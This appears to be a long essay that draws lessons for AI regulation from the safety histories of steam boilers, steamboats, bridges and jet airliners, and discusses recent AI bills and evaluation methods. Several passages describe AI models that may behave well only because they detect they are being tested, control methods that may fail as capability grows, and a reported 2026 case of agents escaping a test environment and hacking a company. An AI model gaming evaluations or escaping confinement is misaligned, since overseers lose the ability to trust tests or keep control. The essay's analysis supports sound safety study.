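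An insurer has a reason to inspect a boiler only if an explosion would cost it more than the inspections. Bartrip writes that owners often bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get cheap inspection, and that with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not inspect. Victims bore most of the losses. The law made it very hard for injured workers to win damages from an employer, and a boilermaker told Parliament that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Insurers lobbied to make owners legally responsible, because owners who might have to pay damages would want insurance. French mining engineers, by contrast, often blamed the workers in their reports, because an explosion reflected badly on the engineers' own inspections.

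Fressoz and Bartrip disagree about how much the insurers achieved. Fressoz gives their inspections much of the credit for the fall in British explosions from the 1870s. Bartrip points out that in 1870 private inspectors examined fewer than 20,000 boilers, under a fifth of the total, and that their customers may already have been the careful owners. Insurers could not shut down a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew its policy, and some boilers they rejected stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Steel was also replacing wrought iron in those years. The gap between 2 and 6 explosions per 10,000 boilers therefore probably overstates the effect of inspection. By the 1880s, however, insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers, so careful owners alone are less likely to explain the national decline.

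Parliament itself did little. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade, a government department, investigate them, but it did not require boiler inspections. Before the Act, only coroners' juries investigated explosions, and only when somebody died. They almost always found that the death was accidental.

### Did the Steamboat Acts fail?

Lindsey applies the American part of this history to S.B. 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. The bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to assess their models' risks and be able to shut the models down completely. Lindsey argues that it repeated the mistake of 1838 by leaving crucial technical details for officials to settle later. The note lists the Steamboat Acts under "Regulatory Efforts That Failed to Prevent Harms".

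That heading suits the 1838 Act much better than the 1852 Act. Lindsey concedes that the second law "undoubtedly helped the industry to become safer", but counts the *Sultana* and other later accidents against it. The estimates of Langlois and colleagues suggest that the law prevented most explosions, though not the worst one. People still died on steamboats from other causes. According to contemporary figures that Osborne summarizes, explosions caused 93 of the 487 deaths on American steamboats in the first eleven months of 1860, and collisions caused 308.

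The contrast between the 1838 and 1852 steamboat laws fits Lindsey's main lesson, that safety laws need exact technical rules. But exact rules helped when they came from knowledge of how the machine failed. Congress could write them in 1852 because the Franklin Institute had spent years blowing up boilers in experiments. Britain's red flag law was also exact, with a speed limit of two miles per hour in towns, yet Lindsey treats it as a failure.

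S.B. 1047 did set exact thresholds, covering models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Analysts whom Lindsey cites expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would have stopped covering models trained with about that much. The amount of computing is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, as a boiler's size is to its pressure. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, took about 3% of the threshold to train, yet it beat leading models from a few months earlier on one test of general ability.

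### The AI bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main AI proposals before the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as passenger steamboats needed a certificate before they could sail. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

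The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the version introduced in July would require developers to disclose safety incidents, as the 1882 Act did for explosions, and submit to review by independent organizations. The government would license these organizations, which would resemble the British boiler insurers except that they would not have to pay if a model they had approved caused a disaster. An assessor who depends on the developer for fees and bears none of the loss is closer to the $5 inspector of 1838. The bill's sponsors seem to have seen this danger. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the July text has rules on assessors' conflicts of interest and requires a yearly review of their independence.

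Amodei's plan of November 2026 overlaps with all three bills. It calls for mandatory outside tests, a government power to block unsafe models, and independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The British insurers' experience supports putting evaluators inside, since their engineers found corrosion that an outside check would have missed. Companies would also remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In 1852, by contrast, Congress tightened inspection but, at the owners' urging, dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

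All these plans need inspectors who understand AI and do not profit from it. Judges in 1838 struggled to find independent steamboat inspectors because people who knew the trade tended to have money in it. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate the leading AI systems work for the companies that build them. Better pay could help, as the salaries of 1852 probably did, but a government would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in the world.

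### What an AI inspector could measure

A boiler inspector compared a boiler's working pressure with the pressure it could bear. AI evaluators can partly measure a model's capabilities, which correspond to the working pressure, for instance by testing whether the model can break into a computer network. They have no accepted way to measure how capable a model can become before its developer's safeguards fail, which corresponds to the pressure a boiler can bear. Amodei's plan would let the government stop a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Someone would have to decide what counts as a matching improvement, without a formula like the French one for boilers.

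The cold-water test has no good equivalent for AI either. It worked because a boiler responds to pressure the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI system might behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. Evaluators also cannot safely push a model until it fails if the failure in question is the loss of human control.

Without a test, people can still learn by counting accidents, and boilers suited this unusually well. Suppose an insurer inspects 20,000 boilers. It should expect 12 explosions a year if the annual rate is 6 per 10,000, but only 4 if the rate is 2 per 10,000, so within a few years it would know whether its boilers were doing better than the rest. Each explosion did limited harm, killing about one and a half people on average in Britain in the 1860s. Small explosions were also good evidence about large ones. The *Sultana*'s boilers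 burst for the same kinds of reasons as a sawmill's, and the explosion killed far more people mainly because far more were aboard.

AI has small accidents too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If incidents like this have the same causes as a much larger loss of control, then reporting and investigating them could do for AI what the Board of Trade's inquiries were meant to do for boilers. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could win enough votes to override a presidential veto. But a more capable system might fail in ways that weaker ones never did, in which case a count of past incidents would give false comfort. The count also could not include a failure that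 left nobody able to change the rules.

An insurer could price the common harms, such as a customer-service system that promises refunds it should not. These losses are frequent and limited in size, though they are less independent than boiler explosions. A boiler explosion in Leeds did not cause one in Hull, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model and suffer from the same flaw on the same day. Very large losses would exceed what any insurer or developer could pay. Steamboat owners with no money had little to fear from a lawsuit, and a rich AI company is in the same position once the damage exceeds everything it owns. Liability would do little to deter harm on that scale, so a government that wanted to prevent it would need the power to refuse permission beforehand.

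## Bridges that failed when designs outgrew experience

The computer scientist Stuart Russell once remarked that no one in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", just about building bridges. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the remark in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* to argue that safety is part of ordinary engineering, including in AI. Engineers build in small steps, design for several goals at once, test before use and keep adjusting. Pinker thinks nobody clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He adds in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) that even his food processor has a safety guard.

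Russell himself is less relaxed, arguing in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* that solving the problem of control should be as intrinsic to AI research as containment is to fusion research. The field could fail to meet that demand. When Pinker repeated the bridge remark in a debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell answered that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how a design could fail. He also doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuits.

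Bridges have fallen down, though, including some by the most respected engineers of their day. How they fell shows how far Pinker's argument reaches.

### The Tay Bridge and the wind

The Tay Bridge in Scotland, nearly two miles long, was the longest in the world when it opened in June 1878. On the night of December 28, 1879, its thirteen highest spans fell into the river during a gale, taking a train with them. Everyone on board died. The inquiry estimated 74 or 75 deaths, though only 59 are certain.

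The bridge had passed its official test. According to the inquiry reports that Banerjee reprints, the inspector sent six coupled 73-ton locomotives across it at 40 miles an hour, and the girders bent only moderately. He also wanted to see a train cross in a high wind, but he did not make that a condition of opening the line.

Thomas Bouch, the designer of the Tay Bridge, had allowed for a wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot. He had used 30 in 1866 for a proposed bridge over the Forth, according to *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*. *Wind Theory*, on the same site, notes that French and American engineers were using 40 to 50. Bouch took the lowest figure recommended to him, while his clients were pressing for a quick, cheap bridge.

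Bouch had asked for advice. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, also on Martin's site, quotes his letter of 1869 to William Yolland, chief inspector of railways at the Board of Trade. Bouch asked whether he had to consider wind on open lattice girders with spans under 200 feet. Yolland replied that his department ignored it up to 200 feet. Later, to save the cost of a pier, Bouch lengthened eleven of the high spans to 245 feet and two to 227. The advice had a stated limit, and the design went past it. (Yolland went on to serve as one of the three members of the inquiry.)

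Engineers still argue about how much of the damage the wind did by itself. The Open University's *Myths persist* argues that wind alone did not bring the bridge down, because the structure had already deteriorated before the storm. Martin replies that a strong enough wind would eventually have destroyed it anyway. On both accounts, the bridge was much weaker than Bouch thought. He had believed the diagonal iron ties bracing the piers would hold 32.5 tons, but those that investigators tested from the wreckage broke at an average of 24.1.

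The Open University's *Conclusion of the BoT enquiry* records that the inquiry found neither the Board of Trade nor the engineering profession had any rule about wind pressure on railway structures, and that it asked for one. Bouch lost the commission to bridge the Forth to John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, who built a massive cantilever bridge. Parliament told the Board of Trade to inspect it at every stage.

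### What a safety margin covers

Engineers usually express a safety margin as a ratio, the strength of a part divided by the load they expect it to carry. The norm in Bouch's time was about 4. A designer who believed that a tie could hold 32.5 tons would therefore let it carry

32.5 / 4 ≈ 8.1 tons

The real ties held only 24.1 tons, which lowers the ratio to about 3. That margin is still comfortable, because the tie would survive almost three times the expected wind force. Margins are meant to cover iron that is weaker than labeled and storms that are worse than those on record.

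If the wind pushed five times as hard as Bouch assumed, which American Scientist (2004) gives as a possible figure for that night, the load on the tie would be about 41 tons and the tie would break. According to The Open University, Baker put the pressure at no more than 15 pounds per square foot, one and a half times Bouch's figure. The load would then be about 12 tons and a sound tie would hold, so loose fittings and poor maintenance would have to explain the collapse. This calculation is only an illustration, because Bouch thought the wind would put almost no force on the ties and so had little reason to work out a margin for them.

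That omission is the important one, because a safety factor multiplies only the loads that the designer has included. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which applies the idea of safety factors to the design of AI systems, describes how a modern designer simulates many variants of a bridge and requires every force to stay below a third of the steel's strength. The steelmaker can supply good figures for how much that strength varies. But if the simulation leaves out a mechanism, the only protection against it is whatever margin the other loads leave unused, which may be plenty or none.

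The German engineer Joachim Scheer studied many bridge collapses and found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010) summarizes the explanation as either calculations that omitted certain possibilities or gross rashness on somebody's part.

### Quebec and the weight of the bridge itself

The Forth Bridge was a success, and engineers around the world copied its cantilever form, in which each half of a span reaches out from its pier like a bracket. The Quebec Bridge over the St. Lawrence was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's. It collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 of the 86 workers present.

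The Quebec Bridge's designers had underestimated its dead weight, the weight of the bridge itself. The stress from dead weight rises with a bridge's size. Doubling every dimension makes the bridge eight times as heavy but gives the supporting steel only four times the cross-section, so the stress doubles. The engineers had lengthened the planned span from 1,600 feet to 1,800 and never properly revised their early estimate of the weight. Enlarging every part in that proportion would add 42% to the weight and 12.5% to the stress it causes.

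Quebec is an exception to Scheer's rule, because every bridge designer knew about dead weight and a fresh calculation would have shown the danger. The failure was largely organizational. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, supervised the work without ever visiting the site. The principal design engineer did visit, but he had no field experience and could not interpret the warning signs.

The replacement, a much heavier cantilever with the same span, opened in 1917 and still stands. For longer spans, engineers turned to suspension bridges.

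### Tacoma Narrows and a load nobody had considered

Early suspension bridges had a bad record in wind. John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied the failures and added diagonal cables to his own bridges to limit motion. His twentieth-century successors thought these cables unnecessary and left them out, while making their decks narrower and thinner. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a main span of 2,800 feet, with a deck 39 feet wide and girders 8 feet deep. A yardstick with the same ratio of thickness to length would be a tenth of an inch thick. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the deck twisted until it broke apart in a wind of 42 miles per hour, though no people died.

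The designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, and a push from a 42 mph wind was well within what the bridge could bear. They had not considered what happens when the deck's own movement changes the force of the air on it. A simplified equation for the twist of the deck, θ, is

Iθ″ + (c − bv)θ′ + kθ = 0

Here I is the deck's inertia, k its stiffness, c the friction that damps its motion, v the wind speed, and b a measure of how strongly the air pushes the deck in the direction it is already turning. In a light wind, c is larger than bv and any twisting dies away. Once v exceeds c/b, the middle term changes sign and each swing is bigger than the last. Stronger cables would let the deck swing further before something broke, but they would not change that sign.

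Here too, engineers had warnings before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. By the end of the 1930s, several slender suspension bridges were moving in ways their designers had not expected, and engineers added cables without agreeing on where to put them. After the collapse, engineers built stiffer decks and routinely tested models in wind tunnels, which the Wright brothers had used to study wings almost forty years earlier.

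### Why success leads to longer spans

The British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of such failures in 1977. Brady, in *The 30 Year Failure Cycle*, reports that they examined 143 accidents and found a recurring weakness in well-established types of bridge. After a type succeeds, designers lengthen its spans and reduce its safety margins. Over the years they forget the original method's assumptions and the limits of its validity. Eventually an effect that was negligible in the shorter bridges determines whether the newest one stands. Most of these designers followed the accepted rules. Sibly and Walker attributed the collapses to the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

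Their earliest example is the Dee Bridge in Britain, a cast-iron beam railway bridge that spanned almost 100 feet. The government inspector who approved it in 1846 opposed this kind of construction, but virtually admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge fell the next year. The Tay Bridge is a weaker example of a design outgrowing experience, since other engineers had already built spans as long as its longest.

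The American engineer Henry Petroski popularized the study's most striking pattern, a major collapse about every thirty years. The collapses came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. In 1970, two bridges of a newer type, the steel box girder, fell during construction. The pattern rests on four intervals, of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, between a handful of bridges that Sibly and Walker picked from a much longer list. They admitted that it might be coincidence, but wondered whether one generation of engineers was failing to pass on what it knew to the next.

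Petroski used the rhythm to predict that a large cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from its towers on straight cables, would fail around 2000, according to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Bridge Troubled Waters*. None had failed by 2004, and he proposed that London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that had swayed alarmingly in 2000 but hurt nobody, fulfilled the prediction. When a highway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that this date "might still be in the range". A forecast with such flexible dates and criteria is very hard to refute. The cases support Petroski's account of how designers overreach much better than they support his timetable.

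The Millennium Bridge does illustrate that account. AISC (2006) explains that its designers assumed people push only downward on a bridge. Walkers also push slightly from side to side, and when a deck begins to sway they fall into step to keep their balance, which makes it sway more. Road bridges in Auckland and San Francisco had swung sideways under crowds in 1975 and 1987, but footbridge designers generally treated these cases as anomalies. In Paris, engineers tested a new footbridge with 150 people dancing to a beat, and it still swayed on opening day.

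### From longer spans to stronger models

The same thing could happen to a method for controlling AI. Let x be a model's capability, with today's best model at 1, and suppose the method has two sources of error. One is familiar and equals x. The other, which nobody has noticed, equals 0.01x³. Today the unnoticed error is 1% of the familiar one. At x = 2 it is 4%, still easy to miss. At x = 10 the two are equal, and at x = 20 the unnoticed error is four times as large. A developer who has tested the method at 1 and 2 has good reason to trust it at 2.5 but little reason to trust it at 20.

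These numbers are invented, and there may be no such error. Russell suggests one possible error, which is leaving something people care about out of an AI system's goals. He argues that a system that is very good at reaching those goals will often push the missing thing to an extreme. His example is the color of the sky, which nobody lists as a human value because nobody can change it. Leaving it out does no harm while systems are weak. Russell wrote for Edge that researchers did not yet understand how much greater capability increases the harm from small errors of this kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said he did not know whether systems that behave well would continue to do so as they became more intelligent. Developers have since trained far more capable models, but good behavior in those models is mainly evidence about them and their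 near successors.

An engineer can also measure a span in feet and see how far it exceeds the previous record. AI has no such measure. Pinker denies that intelligence is a single scale, and if he is right, the comparison with bridges is more worrying. A new model might stay within the tested range in most skills but exceed it in one, such as recognizing when it is being tested, without its developer noticing.

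### How bridges became safe

The optimist can reply that this same process did make bridges very safe. Each collapse gave designers another thing to check, and the fixes lasted. The second Tay Bridge is still in use. In January 2002 it withstood a gust of 105 miles per hour during a storm, though the operators stopped the trains. The newer failures are also milder. London closed the Millennium Bridge after three days, engineers added dampers to absorb the motion, and it reopened in 2002.

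Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a researcher who expects AI to follow this course, with smaller failures that people can learn from before any that could cause extinction. They object that nobody knows how a system might fail. Despite his worries, Russell said in 2020 that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings.

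The history of bridges partly supports this hope, since warnings came before the Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges failed, but the people who received them did not understand them in time. AI is now in a long period of great technical change, and Petroski (1995) writes in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* that engineers seem to have heeded the lessons of failure least during such periods, including the century of bridge building that ended in the 1930s.

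Wind tunnels are the best evidence for optimism, because they let engineers discover a dangerous motion before a bridge falls. But a small model is useful only if engineers know how to scale its behavior up to the full-size bridge. For a twisting deck, the ratio v/(fB) must be the same for the model and the bridge, where v is the wind speed, f the frequency of the twisting and B the width of the deck. If the model is one-fiftieth as wide as the bridge and twists at ten times the frequency, a wind of 8.4 mph in the tunnel corresponds to 42 mph at the bridge.

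AI developers also experiment on small models before training large ones, and they have formulas that predict fairly well how accuracy improves with size. They have no comparable formula for predicting whether a method of control will keep working as models grow. To build one, they would need small models that escape control for the same reasons large ones would, and a way to know that the reasons were the same.

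## Airplanes from the Wright brothers to the Boeing 737 MAX

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Ohio, built a wind tunnel in 1901, two years before they had an airplane and long before bridge engineers began using wind tunnels. In June 2023, Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, suggested their caution as a model for anyone developing a technology with catastrophic risks. His essay, *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, appeared on The Roots of Progress and on LessWrong, where readers argued about what it meant for AI.

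### Control before power

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already shown that a person could glide. According to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, he designed 16 gliders and made thousands of flights. In 1896 he lost control of a glider, fell and broke his neck. Culick calls him the first hang glider pilot and the first flight fatality.

The Wrights decided that control was the main problem. Wilbur wrote that once a machine was under proper control in all conditions, the motor problem would be solved quickly. A motor failure would then cause only a slow descent. So the brothers spent years on gliders before they added an engine.

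The Wright brothers first tested steering without a pilot. Wilbur thought that twisting the wings would make one tip rise and the other fall. Mississippi State University's *Doing It Wright* describes how the brothers built a five-foot kite with two wings, one above the other, twisted the wings in the breeze and saw the kite roll as they had hoped. They later flew full-size gliders as kites too, so that a crash would hurt nobody. When they climbed aboard, at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, they stayed low over soft sand. Wilbur explained, "Carelessness and overconfidence are usually more dangerous than deliberately accepted risks."

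Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected. They had calculated the lift, L, with a standard formula:

L = kSV²C

Here S is the area of the wing, V the speed of the air, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the pressure of moving air, called the Smeaton coefficient. With lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour, engineers usually took k to be 0.005. *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (Greydanus, 2020) recounts that the Wrights found this value was wrong. Their own figure was about 0.0033, which meant a wing would produce only about two-thirds of the lift engineers had calculated.

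They also doubted Lilienthal's figures for C. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* describes how they mounted a free-turning wheel on a bicycle, with a curved plate and a flat one attached to it. They set the plates so that the forces on them would cancel if Lilienthal's figures were right, then pedaled hard. The wheel turned, so either his data or his method was wrong. The bicycle was too crude for exact measurements, so they built the wind tunnel, with balances made from hacksaw blades and bits of wire.

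The tunnel also saved time. Building one glider a year, the brothers could have taken several lifetimes to find a workable design. In a single winter with the tunnel, they tried more than 200 wing shapes and studied about 45 closely, according to Just A Car Guy (2021).

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, started before the Wrights and had more money. According to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, his airplane plunged into the Potomac seconds after launch on December 8, 1903, following more than 15 years of research. The Wrights flew nine days later. Crawford takes Langley's failure as evidence against putting power before control, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The airplane was hardly in the air long enough for steering to matter, and Langley blamed the launching gear. He had also tested small models, some of which flew well. But the models carried no pilot,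 so they could not show whether a pilot could steer the full-size airplane, which also had a weaker frame for its weight than the models did.

The Wrights' method got them safely to the first powered flight, but flying remained dangerous. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration for the US Army. He was badly hurt, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died. According to a University of Houston account, many young airmen died in Wright Flyers and other early aircraft before designers eliminated basic flaws, and designers often had to learn the same lesson several times.

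Crawford thinks experts in each field have to judge how careful to be, and he does not claim that the Wrights' approach would transfer directly to AI. He writes that the Wrights were also lucky because the danger of flying was obvious. By contrast, early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with bare hands, and surgeons later had to amputate many of those hands.

### What would a wind tunnel for AI be?

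Crawford writes that the Wrights could not have solved the control problem without building and testing an airplane. A commenter on LessWrong called this technically true but misleading, because testing an airplane that nobody could control was so dangerous that the brothers had to solve most of the problem some other way. They had no reliable theory, but they learned from kites, birds, a wind tunnel and tests of separate parts, so they needed few dangerous flights. The commenter asked what the equivalent of a wind tunnel or a kite would be for AI.

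The obvious candidates for an AI equivalent of the Wrights' wind tunnel are small models and sealed computer environments. The tunnel was useful because air flows around a small wing much as it flows around a large one, and because nothing that happened in the tunnel could hurt anyone outside it. AI developers can't count on either condition, because they don't know how well methods for controlling small models will work on larger ones, and an AI can escape from a sealed environment. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that its agents hacked another company in July 2026. The hack began when agents under evaluation escaped from their test environment.

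The Wrights also found that testing parts separately can miss problems in how they work together. In 1902 they added a fixed tail to steady their glider. In some turns the tail and the twisted wings worked against each other, and the glider spiraled into the sand. The brothers discovered this only by flying the whole machine, and fixed it by making the tail movable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the lessons that AI developers have not learned from past disasters: a system made of safe components can still be unsafe, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. A developer who has tested a model, a filter and a monitoring program separately still has to test them together.

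Another commenter, a biologist, thought the comparison had a deeper flaw, because people worry that AI will work against them. A closer parallel would be airplanes that might "decide" to fly safely until someone had invented jet engines and then all crash at once. Unlike a wing, an AI system might have a stake in the result of a test. If it does, it may behave well whether or not it is safe, so good results are weak evidence about the failure that people fear most.

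AI models have at least part of the ability needed to do this. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently as a result. But Barkett and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot verify that whatever makes a system safe in tests will also make it safe in deployment.

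Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for machines that behave differently when tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that the cars carried software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. People wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI system might learn such behavior in training without anyone intending it. Checking the cars in ordinary use also worked because a polluting car does limited harm while researchers collect the data.

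Another commenter rejected the premise that AI will be an adversary, saying that AI has developed like a normal technology. The commenter argued that pessimists had assumed AI systems would seek power almost without limit, that no such behavior had appeared, and that this was evidence against the pessimists' view.

The strength of that evidence depends on what the pessimists expected to see by then. Suppose someone who thinks AI is harmless gives a 99% chance that early models will look harmless, and a pessimist who expects trouble only from much stronger systems gives 95%. Seeing harmless-looking models then multiplies the odds in favor of the first view by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the pessimist had expected early trouble and given only 50%, the odds would nearly double. The commenter could fairly reply that there is also little reason to be confident in a theory that predicts so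 little difference. The July 2026 escape counts somewhat against the commenter, since those agents broke out of their confinement, but it does not show that they had a lasting goal or were waiting for an opportunity.

### LeCun's turbojet

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has used jet engines to argue that people are worrying about AI safety too early and in the wrong way. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, TechSpot quoted him comparing it to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* gives a version of the comparison set in 1920.

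He gave the argument at more length in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He compared the fear that a slightly flawed superintelligence would immediately take over to imagining that the first transatlantic jet would carry a thousand passengers across the ocean without any earlier test, which nobody would do. Airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become very safe, he said, and designing a reliable turbojet takes real expertise, even though anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for one to blow up.

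LeCun claims that nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design for it, and that reliability comes from repeated refinement. The first claim depends on his view that large language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. If he is right, people would learn little from current models about how to make a superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks superintelligence will develop from these models would say that the design already exists, at least in outline, and that the safety work should be done now.

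LeCun said that explaining how turbojets became safe would take complicated mechanical engineering and thermodynamics, so he does not claim that engineers managed without theory. But they acquired much of that knowledge along the way, some of it from crashes.

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing all 56 people aboard. Government investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because the metal had developed fatigue cracks. De Havilland's own specimen had survived some 16,000 cycles in a similar test, but the company had earlier overloaded it to check its strength, which happened to make the metal more resistant to cracking. De Havilland had tested its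 design, as LeCun would want, and still overestimated how long the fuselage would last, even though a fuselage cannot deliberately deceive its testers.

TIME's editors pointed out in a note added to the interview that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 30,434 deaths aboard commercial jets since 1959. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins, 2025) puts the toll for all civilian aviation at about 185,000. Each crash killed at most a few hundred people, and engineers could then change the next airplane. LeCun's method would not help if nobody could correct the first serious failure to control a superintelligence.

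Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that aviation had decades to reach its present safety, while AI is advancing faster than human institutions adapt. The airliners in LeCun's example improved from one model to the next because investigators, regulators and designers had time to react to each accident.

### How flying became safe

Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* reports that in 1959, at the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures. Ten years later the rate was below 5. Boeing reports that it fell a further 60% between the last two decades. Commercial jets made 33.1 million departures in 2025. At the 1959 rate, more than 1,150 of those flights would have ended in a fatal accident, about three a day.

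The newest figures differ because organizations count different things. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes propeller aircraft with turbine engines. Boeing counts only jets. Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025* quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Dividing the accidents by the flights gives the rates for Boeing and IATA:

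| Count for 2025 | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 3 | 0.09 |
| ICAO, quoted by Human Progress | 4 | 0.11 |
| IATA | 8 | 0.21 |

Boeing's count leaves out Air India Flight 171, the deadliest crash of 2025, because an ICAO group had not yet assigned it a category. The crash killed 241 people on board. Accidents are so rare that a single year's figures tell us little. IATA found one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. On any of these counts, flying is more than a hundred times safer than it was in 1959.

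Certification is part of the reason. Before airlines can fly a new type of airplane, its manufacturer must show a regulator that the design meets published safety rules. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A failure that would destroy the airplane must usually have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. Nobody can confirm a probability that low by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and all the jets in Boeing's statistics together have flown only about two billion hours since 1959.

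Engineers calculate the probability instead. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the airplane has two that fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which meets the standard. One sensor alone would miss it by a factor of 10,000. The calculation works only if the failures really are independent, and only if engineers have correctly judged which failures would be catastrophic. AI developers have no established failure rates to multiply, and two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

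When certification fails, accident investigators find out why. The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires countries to investigate accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full, so it can expose a regulator's mistakes as well as a manufacturer's. Crews can also report errors and near misses without blame through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gives analysts warnings from flights that did not crash. Barkett and colleagues want similar independent investigations and blame-free reporting for AI.

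IATA found that even in aviation, countries had completed only 63% of their accident reports for 2019–2023 as the convention requires. The share was 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate in 2025. Poorer countries may struggle with both investigation and safety, so this does not show that missing reports cause crashes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these protections existed when two new Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people.

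Barkett and colleagues trace the cause to competition. Boeing's rival Airbus had announced the A320neo, and Boeing could respond by designing a new airplane or modifying the 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper. If regulators accepted the MAX as a variant of the old 737, airlines could also avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. But the MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically.

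MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the tail and had it rely on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the airplane and the oncoming air, although the airplane carried two. On both flights, the sensor in use gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it. The rule against single faults did not prevent this reliance on one sensor because Boeing had not classed a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic. Its engineers had assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds.

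Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing also relied on an analogy, pointing regulators to the same subsystem in a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, as sufficient evidence that the 737 MAX's version was safe. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, and the 737 MAX's did not. By Bartha's test, the analogy fails because the second sensor helped make the tanker's system safe.

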